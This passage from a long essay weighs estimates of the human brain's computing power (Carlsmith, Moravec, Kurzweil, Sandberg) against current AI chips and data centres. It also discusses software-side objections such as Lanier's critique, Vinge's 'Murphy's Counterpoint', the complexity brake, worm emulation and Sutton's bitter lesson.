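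The experiment is good evidence that this model of a neuron does more than add up its inputs, but weaker evidence that imitating a brain would require 10^21 FLOP/s. The network imitated another program, so any mistakes in the detailed model carry over to the result. A smaller network might have worked almost as well, or the brain might use only a small part of what the cell can do. The experiment also used random inputs. In a 2018 study that Carlsmith also lists, Ujfalussy and colleagues gave input patterns like those in a living brain to a detailed model of a different type of cortical neuron. They could predict its voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single curve to the total. Because of the different cell type and a smaller set of predictions, the study doesn't contradict Beniaguev's result, but it suggests that ordinary brain activity may not use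 all the complexity that random inputs reveal.

An accuracy score also does not show which of a neuron model's prediction errors matter. Carlsmith compares such predictions to a model of human conversation that gets the volume, common sounds and turn-taking right but never produces a meaningful sentence. To judge whether a neuron model is good enough, researchers would have to know what the neuron contributes to the brain's work, which they do not yet know for most of the brain.

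Some whole-brain estimates assume that dendrites do a lot of computing. One from 2015, which Carlsmith lists at 10^21 FLOP/s, treats each dendrite as a small filter like those in image-recognition networks. Its author considered this a lower limit because it leaves out chemical processes inside the cell.

The same disagreement split the 1992 workshop that Vinge described. By his account, the participants generally agreed that minds could exist in nonbiological material and that algorithms are central to them, but they disputed how much computing hardware a brain contains. Two minorities proposed different gaps between the supercomputers of the time and the brain. These gaps can be turned into rough estimates using Moravec's figures for supercomputers, which are about 10^9 calculations per second in 1990 and 10^12 in 1998. A gap of at most a thousand puts the brain at no more than 10^12 to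 10^15 calculations per second. The other minority, which suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, proposed a gap of up to ten billion, which puts the brain at up to 10^19 to 10^22. Estimates from recent decades still fall largely within or between those two ranges, so better neuroscience has not yet eliminated either position.

### Chemical signals and the level of detail

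Counting spikes leaves out other ways that neurons communicate. They release chemicals that drift through the space between cells and change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Some neurons also pass electrical signals directly to each other. The brain contains about 85 billion cells that are not neurons, and some of these may help process information as well as keep neurons healthy.

None of this necessarily adds much to the total. Because a drifting chemical affects many neurons at once, a program may be able to calculate its effect once for the whole group instead of separately at every synapse. If the non-neuronal cells needed as much computation per cell as the neurons, they would only double the computation needed to simulate cells, which is a small change in a range of four orders of magnitude. Carlsmith thought it plausible, though not at all clear, that signals other than ordinary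 spikes would account for a minor share of the computation.

The estimate could be far higher if it includes the chemistry inside each cell. Thagard (2002) treated proteins as the brain's processors and estimated 10^21 calculations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. A simplified model of groups of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of spiking neurons 10^18, and a simulation of the cell's chemical reactions 10^25. Following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43. At a workshop on brain simulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between the spiking network and the chemical reactions, which differ in required computing power by a factor of ten million.

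Carlsmith prefers a low figure mainly because a cell can influence the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends. Billions of protein reactions may take place inside a neuron, but a program that produces the right output signals for every set of inputs reproduces everything the other cells receive. Similarly, an engineer can replace an old telephone exchange without copying its relays, as long as the new one connects every call correctly. The argument works for any internal process whose effect on the output has a short description. It doesn't show that such a description exists for neurons, and some neuroscientists suspect that molecules at the synapse do a substantial amount of computing. The estimate should also include the processes that change a neuron's behaviour as it learns, since a brain whose synapses never changed could not do much of what people do.

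Much of the disagreement comes from what people assume before they have evidence. Some of Carlsmith's experts started with simple models that had worked in a few cases and asked for a reason to add detail, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and asked for proof that any of it could be left out. Neither side can easily produce the evidence the other wants, because existing instruments cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once or stimulate them in arbitrary patterns.

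### Limits from energy and communication

It may be possible to calculate an upper limit on the brain's computing power without knowing how neurons work. Under Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase per second. In 2016, Sandberg used this to calculate a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. He took the minimum heat at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21, which would lower the limit to about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

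Real neurons are probably far less efficient than that. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If that held for all the energy the brain uses, a ceiling of about 10^22 operations per second would fall to between 10^14 and 10^17, close to the range from the synapse count. The comparison is rough, because these operations handle single bits and a FLOP involves many of them. Still, unless the brain computes while erasing very little information, 10^21 FLOP/s would require it to run close to a physical limit that its cells seem to miss by a wide margin. Carlsmith did not consider the energy argument conclusive, but he and several of the experts found this kind of reasoning persuasive.

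AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, based its estimate on communication instead. Engineers rate some supercomputers by how many links in a large network they can follow per second. AI Impacts estimated that the brain's neurons pass signals along 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. The few computers it examined could follow about 1.7 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s, and if brains have the same ratio, they perform about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is little reason to expect the same ratio, because communication over long distances takes a lot of resources in a supercomputer, whereas a brain stores its memories and does its processing in the same place. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates closely and gave them little weight.

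### Whether brains perform operations at all

A more basic objection is that "operations per second" may not be a property of brains. A brain has no standard clock, does a vast number of things in parallel, and uses noisy signals that are partly continuous. A FLOP/s estimate may therefore describe the computer used for comparison rather than the brain.

Carlsmith accepts much of this and replies with an analogy. Suppose a river has a steel bridge and somebody wants to build a brick one. The builder can ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s likewise requires only that a computer with that much power could turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, even if the brain performs nothing like a FLOP. Most scientists accept that some computer could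 do so, though the physicist Roger Penrose, for one, disputes it.

This reply changes what B means in the "simple math" argument. The argument's first step treats B as a fact about the brain, but an estimate of this kind gives an amount of computation that would be sufficient for the brain's tasks. The smallest sufficient amount could be much lower, because studying how the brain does a task does not reveal the least computation another method would need. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to the most efficient possible at some tasks, which would make the gap small for those. B also depends on what the builder wants to reproduce. Copying a particular person's mind may require far more detail than building a machine that writes equally good software, so an estimate of 10^25 for one purpose and 10^15 for the other can both be right.

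FLOP/s also don't measure a computer's memory or how fast it can move data. Carlsmith assumed that both would be sufficient to keep the processors busy, but on real machines they may not be. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to rebuild the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

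The most important caveat to these estimates is that a machine also needs the right software, and Carlsmith repeated this wherever he gave his conclusions. He noted that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 performed 10^14 FLOP/s, and that the largest supercomputer exceeded the entire range he had estimated from the synapse count. He wrote that this did not mean AI systems as capable as a human brain would appear soon, because somebody would still have to create them, and his report did not examine how hard that would be. In modern AI, "software" includes everything a system has learned in training, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

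The gap can be wide even for a small worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, the highest figure in Carlsmith's range for deep-network models, simulating its nervous system would take only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 3% of what that $10,000 chip could do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

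## Whether chips have overtaken the brain, and whether growth can continue

A single chip matched the human brain's computing power in 2022, by Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nvidia lists its newest GPU, Rubin, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a format developers often use for training. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs reaches 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, almost three times the high end of the range Carlsmith got by counting signals at synapses.

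The research organisation Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The central estimate for the brain is about the same. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That exceeds even the brain estimate that comes from modelling every neuron with a large deep network.

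| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | First GPU to reach it | First supercomputer or data centre to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's synapse count, low end | 10^13 | 2016 (P100) | 2002 (Earth Simulator) |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2017 (V100) | 2005 (BlueGene/L) |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 2022 (H100, almost exactly equal) | 2008 (Roadrunner) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | none | 2013 (Tianhe-2) |
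| Carlsmith's synapse count, high end | 10^17 | none | 2018 (Summit) |
| Deep-network models of neurons, high end | 10^21 | none | 2026 (Colossus 2) |
| Simulation of the chemistry in cells | 10^25 | none | none |

The GPU dates are based on peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The supercomputer dates are based on scores on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. Cerebras advertises 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s for its wafer-sized chip, which would fill two of the gaps in the GPU column if it counts as one chip. The entry for Colossus 2 is the least certain. Epoch AI expected the site to pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026, but Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre whether or not a network connects them, so the total may not be for a single machine.

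By most published estimates, step 3 of the "simple math" argument has therefore already come true. Anyone who denies that a machine has reached hardware parity with the brain now has to argue that the details of the chemistry inside cells matter, or that peak speed is the wrong thing to compare.

### How the predicted dates turned out

Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough by about 2008, and home computers to have the same power before 2030. BlueGene/L passed his figure of 10^14 in 2005. Prices are the best guide to the forecast for home computers. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This measure is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so at 16 bits, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

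The dollar has lost about half its value since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 budget, adjusted for inflation, could probably first buy his 10^14 around the end of 2024. That falls between 2019 and 2029, the dates that his two faster doubling times imply. This is the price of the computation, not of a home computer, because AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and the calculation leaves out the rest of the machine.

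His prediction was much less accurate for memory. Under his rule of one byte for every instruction per second, a brain-like machine would have 100 terabytes of working memory, which nobody can buy for $1,000. Rubin has only 288 gigabytes, or one byte for every 14,000 operations per second.

The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecasts depends on which of his brain estimates one uses. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it around 2010 and personal computers around 2020. Supercomputers were about three years late. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of the required speed, and at the recent rate of improvement a $1,000 computer would match the brain in the late 2030s. Under his 2012 estimate of 10^14, that computer would have arrived at about the same time as Moravec's. Both men predicted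 hardware prices fairly well, and most of Kurzweil's error came from his brain estimate.

### Why peak speed flatters a chip

Much of an AI chip's speed comes from working with short numbers. Rubin performs 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 4 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. It is therefore near the bottom of Carlsmith's range with 64-bit numbers and near the top with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises 5 × 10^16, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some multiplications in which one of the numbers is zero. Short numbers may still be a fair basis for comparison with the brain, since synapses are noisy and Bostrom counted each signal as only five bits.

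Memory capacity is a more serious problem. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses needs one byte, as Moravec assumed, storing their strengths takes about 350 Rubin GPUs, or five racks. With 10^15 synapses, it takes nearly fifty racks. A single Rubin GPU beats the central estimate for the brain's speed but can hold the strengths of only about 0.3% of 10^14 synapses.

A chip must also move numbers from memory to its arithmetic circuits. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second, or about 10^13 16-bit numbers, and perform up to 4 × 10^15 operations per second. To keep those circuits busy, it must use each number about 400 times after reading it. Multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network, allows that much reuse. A program that imitates a brain synapse by synapse might allow very little, because for each arriving spike the chip must read the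 strength of one particular synapse and then perform perhaps 1 to 100 operations.

Supercomputers show how large the loss can be. According to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest machines, China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with a Linpack score of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak. HPCG is a harder test for memory, because the machine must fetch data for almost every calculation. LineShine also leads that ranking, but its score is 2.2 × 10^16, or 1% of its Linpack result (TOP500's *HPCG*, 2026). The Linpack score is more than twenty times the high estimate of 10^17, while the HPCG score is below that estimate.

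Epoch AI estimates that idle periods and maintenance also hold the average power consumption of large AI data centres at 60 to 80% of capacity. This reduces a data centre's yearly output much less than slow memory does. If real work runs at 1% of peak speed, the crossing-time formula gives a crossing almost seven doublings later.

### Power use

Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, which equals the power use of 125 brains at 20 watts each. Whether a GPU is less efficient than a brain depends on how much computation the brain does.

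| If the brain performs | Brain, FLOP/s per watt | Rubin, FLOP/s per watt | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^12 | Rubin, about 3 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^12 | Brain, about 30 times |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 | Brain, about 3,000 times |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^12 | Brain, about 30 million times |

Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that pace, chips would close a thirtyfold gap in about ten years.

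The gap in energy efficiency hardly matters for a single machine, because a Rubin GPU does the work of four brains by the central estimate and uses 25 cents' worth of electricity per hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It matters far more to anyone who wants to run millions of machines. Colossus 2 has a capacity of 1,246 megawatts, enough to power 62 million brains, but by the central estimate its chips do the work of only about 1.5 million.

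### Which growth rate

People who say that computing power grows exponentially may have any of several quantities in mind, and their growth rates differ a great deal.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area, Cerebras chips | 2.6 years | 2019 to 2024 |
| Speed of an AI chip in a given number format | 2.3 years | long-run trend |
| Speed per watt, leading AI chips | 2 years | long-run trend |
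| Speed per dollar, AI chips sold | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
| Speed of the largest AI data centre | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers | 8 years | six months of 2026 |

Transistor density is the measure closest to what Moore's law originally described. Cerebras's three chips all have the same area, so their transistor counts show how density has changed. The count rose from 1.2 trillion in 2019 to 2.6 trillion in 2021 and 4 trillion in 2024, with much slower growth after 2021. Chips have gained speed faster than density alone would allow. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes this partly to designs specialised for AI, and reports further gains from shorter number formats and dedicated circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

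Speed per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, though unevenly. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimates a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time, and twelve quarters of data is little to base a long forecast on.

The seven-month doubling of the largest data centre is mostly the result of increased spending. Epoch AI's figures show quarterly spending on AI chips rising sixteenfold after inflation, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while the computing speed each dollar bought rose two and a half times. A forecaster who extends the seven-month trend is therefore mainly predicting how much companies will spend.

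According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the combined speed of the 500 machines on the supercomputer list rose by only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, and only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Chips were still improving, but AI companies were buying most of them.

### Money, electricity, memory and heat

Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. At the end of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. If that kept growing 2.7 times a year, it would pass $30 trillion in five years, more than a quarter of what the world economy now produces annually. Once spending levels off, purchases of computing power can grow only as fast as speed per dollar, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every seven months.

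Electricity imposes a similar limit. The largest data centre becomes about 3.3 times as fast each year, while chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt, so its power demand has to multiply by about 2.3 each year. If that growth continued from Colossus 2, a single site would need more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts within three years. Known plans fall behind the trend. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Reaching that size would take a doubling about every ten months from July 2026, whereas the trend implies one about every seven. Other companies may announce larger sites, and builders may miss their dates.

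ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that memory and other components have also become increasingly hard to obtain because the largest data-centre companies dominate the market. Memory also improves more slowly than arithmetic. From Blackwell to Rubin, speed on 4-bit numbers rose by a factor of 3.5 but memory capacity by only 1.5, according to figures in CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. Nvidia at first promised a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, as Tom's Hardware reported, and now lists 19.2. If memory continues to lag, peak speed will overstate the practical performance of each new chip a little more than it did for the last.

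Manufacturers can end shortages by building more factories, but they cannot remove the limit set by Landauer's principle, about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit erased. Including its share of the data centre's energy use, Rubin uses about 6 × 10^-13 joules for one 16-bit operation, 200 million times as much. The real margin is smaller, because each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could become about 200,000 times more efficient, which would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or 35 years at the present pace. Engineers will probably have difficulty well before then, because heat causes errors in circuits that switch with very little energy, and wires use energy too. In principle a computer can avoid the limit by not erasing information, but nobody has built a competitive one that does this.

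### The objection to extrapolating

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected that believers in a singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely, although chip engineers have never denied that it will reach physical limits. Like Bostrom, he thought the law had held partly because the industry planned by it. He also objected to applying the curve to fields where nothing similar drives progress. His example is the speed of sending signals from the brain to a computer, which rose from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Some enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020, ignoring how hard the user must concentrate to send each bit.

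Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators Hanson invited in 1998, used a family joke to show how extrapolating growth can mislead. He and his son had worked out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A one-metre child would reach a giraffe's five metres in less than twelve years. The arithmetic is correct but irrelevant, because children do not keep growing that way. Chislenko added that forecasters had earlier extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and that the first two had slowed down. He suspected that people notice a quantity most when it is about to peak, because that is when it is growing most impressively.

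Moravec answered this kind of objection with the history of calculating machines. They went from gears to electromechanical switches, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the cost of computation kept falling with each new technology. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles warning that progress would soon end. Manufacturers then solved the problems with methods that had existed in laboratories for years. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres, and chips have improved greatly since.

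This is good evidence against treating the limits of one technology as the limits of computing. It does not guarantee another replacement, though, and successors are hard to name in advance. Moravec, for example, expected components based on quantum interference to begin replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade, but AI chips still use silicon transistors. The improvements came mainly from changing the design of the chips and shortening the numbers they use. The shortening can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice. Other technologies have also stopped improving after a successful replacement. Jets took over from propellers, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

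The objection is now much weaker against hardware parity itself, because a chip has already reached the central estimate and a later slowdown cannot undo that. It still applies to step 5, which needs chips to keep improving beyond the brain, and to parity for anyone who accepts a high estimate. A single GPU would need between four and five doublings to go from Rubin's speed to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would take about eleven years at the present rate. Reaching 10^21 would take eighteen doublings, which is about as many as the energy limit allows if the chip uses no more power than Rubin.

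## Whether equal hardware means equal ability

Chips have reached the central estimate of the brain's computing power, so the "simple math" argument now depends mainly on its later steps. Step 4 claims that once a machine performs enough operations per second, people can make it as intelligent as a person. The usual objection is that a faster computer running the same program gives the same answers sooner.

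Alexander Chislenko illustrated the limits of faster hardware in 1998 by supposing that programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect. If computers had a million times the memory and speed forty years later, he wrote, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge had made much the same point about a dog's mind. Chislenko thought further progress would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve automatically. He expected automatic evolution to be of limited use where trials are slow or failure is dangerous, as in nuclear power plant software.

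### Lanier's attack on software

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued more broadly in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay Edge published in September 2000, that although hardware was improving exponentially, software was becoming slower and more bloated as it used up the new capacity. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster, yet he had to leave it indexing overnight.

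Part of Lanier's explanation was that the work a program has to do often grows faster than the amount of data. If a program compares every file with every other file, ten times as many files means about a hundred times as much work, so a computer ten times as fast still takes ten times as long. He also blamed what he called brittleness. A small error can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code that programmers have to work around.

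Lanier doubted that a program could escape these problems by rewriting itself, because the parts of a system that change quickly tend not to change very much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, agreed that brain-level hardware is necessary but not sufficient, though he denied that software had stagnated. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, could handle continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. He blamed slow responses on users' constant demand for new functions,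 and estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years.

These figures don't support his argument much. He estimated that processors double in power about every year, which would make hardware a billion times more powerful over thirty years, while developers would become 32 times as productive. The speech programs also ran on much faster computers, so their progress wasn't due to software alone.

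Kurzweil's better reply was that people don't have to write the software of intelligence line by line. In his own field, pattern recognition, programs such as neural networks organise themselves as they process examples, so they can become more complex without more hand-written rules. Lanier's examples were mostly hand-written programs, such as operating systems. Today's large neural networks are much closer to Kurzweil's description than to Lanier's examples, because training sets billions of numbers that no programmer chooses, and a small error in one of them rarely matters.

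### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge had worked out a version of the software objection himself. In his 1998 reply to the commentators, he imagined an analyst in 2050 who has to explain why no singularity ever happened. The analyst might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Vinge's name for the logarithmic link between hardware and software that he described again in his 2005 talk. Measured from today's level, the maximum effectiveness of software, E, is:

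E = E0 + k × log2(C/C0)

E0 and C0 are today's effectiveness and computing power, C is the computing power at a later date, and k is the gain from each doubling. If hardware doubles every d years, there are t/d doublings in t years, so:

E = E0 + k × t/d

Effectiveness rises by the same amount every year instead of growing exponentially. The table below assumes that software starts at 20 points on some scale, hardware doubles every two years, and each doubling adds one point.

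| Years from now | Hardware power | Software effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1,000 | 30 |
| 40 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 60 | about 1 billion | 50 |

Some programs gain little ability from faster hardware. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that checks every possibility must do roughly 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. A computer a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further.

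Murphy's Counterpoint would not keep machines below the human level forever, because linear growth also eventually passes any fixed level. If human ability were at 50 points, software would reach it after sixty years. That would take thirty doublings of the hardware, but the energy limit allows only about eighteen in chips that use no more power than today's. The rest would require more chips and more electricity.

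Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true. He called his wording a bungle because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. Researchers have since found one measurable relationship of this kind, a neural scaling law, which is a formula linking a network's errors to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When model size and the amount of training data were well matched to the training compute, C, loss was roughly proportional to C^(-0.05).

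With an exponent that small, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, a thousand times as much by 29%, and a million times as much by half. This looks a lot like Murphy's Counterpoint, since exponential growth in compute produces slow, steady improvement.

However, a small improvement in loss can mean a large improvement in ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task in about 5% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Whether the Counterpoint describes modern AI therefore depends on which scale is used, and Vinge didn't specify one.

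In 1998, Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers kept designing software by specifying every step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological approaches for very powerful hardware, a singularity was more likely, and he guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. In 2012, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks then spread through most of AI. By Vinge's test, the evidence since 1998 counts against the Counterpoint.

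### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves raised a different difficulty in 2011. Their MIT Technology Review article *The Singularity Isn't Near* disputed Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' summary of their reasoning, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the necessary software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, engineers could copy a brain without fully understanding it, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch.

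Allen and Greaves thought that none of these routes would succeed by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow the scientific route. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In their view, copying the brain fails because a scan of its parts does not show how those parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. They saw no sign that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was improving exponentially, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

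AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves's argument depends on how fast brain science and AI are advancing, which they described only in general terms. Slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that people will miss a particular date. In terms of the crossing-time formula, Allen and Greaves claimed that s, the delay between hardware parity and the software to use it, is long, but they did not estimate it.

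Kurzweil's main argument against Allen and Greaves in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) was that the genome is too small for evolution to have "precisely shaped" every structure in the brain, as they had claimed. He had already used this argument against Lanier. By his 2001 estimate, human DNA contains about 800 million bytes of information, or only 23 million after removing repetition. He estimated that describing the brain's connections would take about a million times the information in the genome. He concluded that DNA can't specify each connection separately and must contain a fairly short recipe for growing repeated structures, which experience then adjusts.

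This is a good argument that the brain's initial design has a short description, but a short description can still be hard to find. Guessing a ten-digit code, for example, may take billions of attempts. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which already has the machinery to read it. In 2001, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. That deadline is about five years away, and neuroscientists have not yet finished a much smaller job.

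### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of whether hardware is what limits brain simulation. Biologists mapped its nervous system decades ago, and one AI chip is more than fast enough to simulate it. Engineers still have not built a complete digital worm, so they must need more than a wiring diagram and enough operations per second.

Researchers can now reproduce parts of the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues that joined the worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. The simulated worm zigzagged towards things that attract it, as real worms do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers the neurons mainly responsible for choosing the worm's most common movements. But it also notes that biologists know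 little about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles make decisions together. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour unresolved.

One reason is that the map leaves out much of what a modeler needs. According to the review *Connectomes*, a wiring diagram does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Researchers often infer whether it excites or inhibits from the chemical the neuron probably releases, and its strength from the number of synapses. Any mistakes carry over into the simulation. The diagram also shows only one state of a nervous system that chemicals and experience keep changing.

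Recording the neurons at work would help, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had yet recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to separate individual spikes. Even a complete recording might fit several models. To choose between them, researchers would have to stimulate particular neurons and watch how the others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of such data a more fundamental limit than hardware, and say that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem.

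They also distinguish a simulation, which matches an animal's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. The distinction matters when judging the zigzagging worm, because a model could reproduce one movement through different causes and then fail in a new situation.

Papers published in October 2026 address both the hardware and the biology. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) brings worm models to a brain-inspired Intel chip. The chip may make the models more convenient to run, but it can't supply the missing measurements. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) examines how much behaviour a fly's wiring can produce before any training.

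The slow progress in emulating the worm supports Allen and Greaves's view that copying a brain is difficult. Some of the delay may reflect a lack of effort, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The delay is also weak evidence about the difficulty of building intelligence from scratch, because AI companies produced systems that write software and solve mathematical problems without first understanding how a worm's nervous system controls its movement.

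### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods that let machines learn by trial and error, gave the best-known defence of computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and methods that rely on large-scale search or learning overtake the program.

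Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to write programs that used human understanding of the game, and they were disappointed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching huge numbers of positions. In Go, programs that learned by playing against themselves later overtook programs built on human knowledge. Speech recognition improved when statistical methods replaced rules based on words and the human vocal tract, and image recognition improved when neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

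Chislenko's point about insects holds for a fixed program, but not for one that learns. With more computing power, developers can train a larger network on more examples, and it may do things that the smaller one could not do at any speed.

Sutton's lesson does not apply to every general method, though. Lanier observed in 2000 that over a decade of attempts to evolve software had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. Evolution is as general a method as learning, and computers had become much faster in that time. Somebody still has to find a method that keeps improving as compute grows. The history of such discoveries is a reason to expect s to be finite, but Sutton offered no way to calculate it, and his examples give no reason to think that anything special happens when a machine reaches the brain's speed.

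### How fast methods improve

Measuring algorithmic efficiency makes the dispute over software easier to judge. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is only one problem, but it is the opposite of Lanier's experience with his laptop.

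*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, training efficiency almost tripled each year, while the computing speed a dollar buys in AI chips grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, December 2025) combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and found somewhat higher rates of improvement, though still broadly consistent with earlier work.

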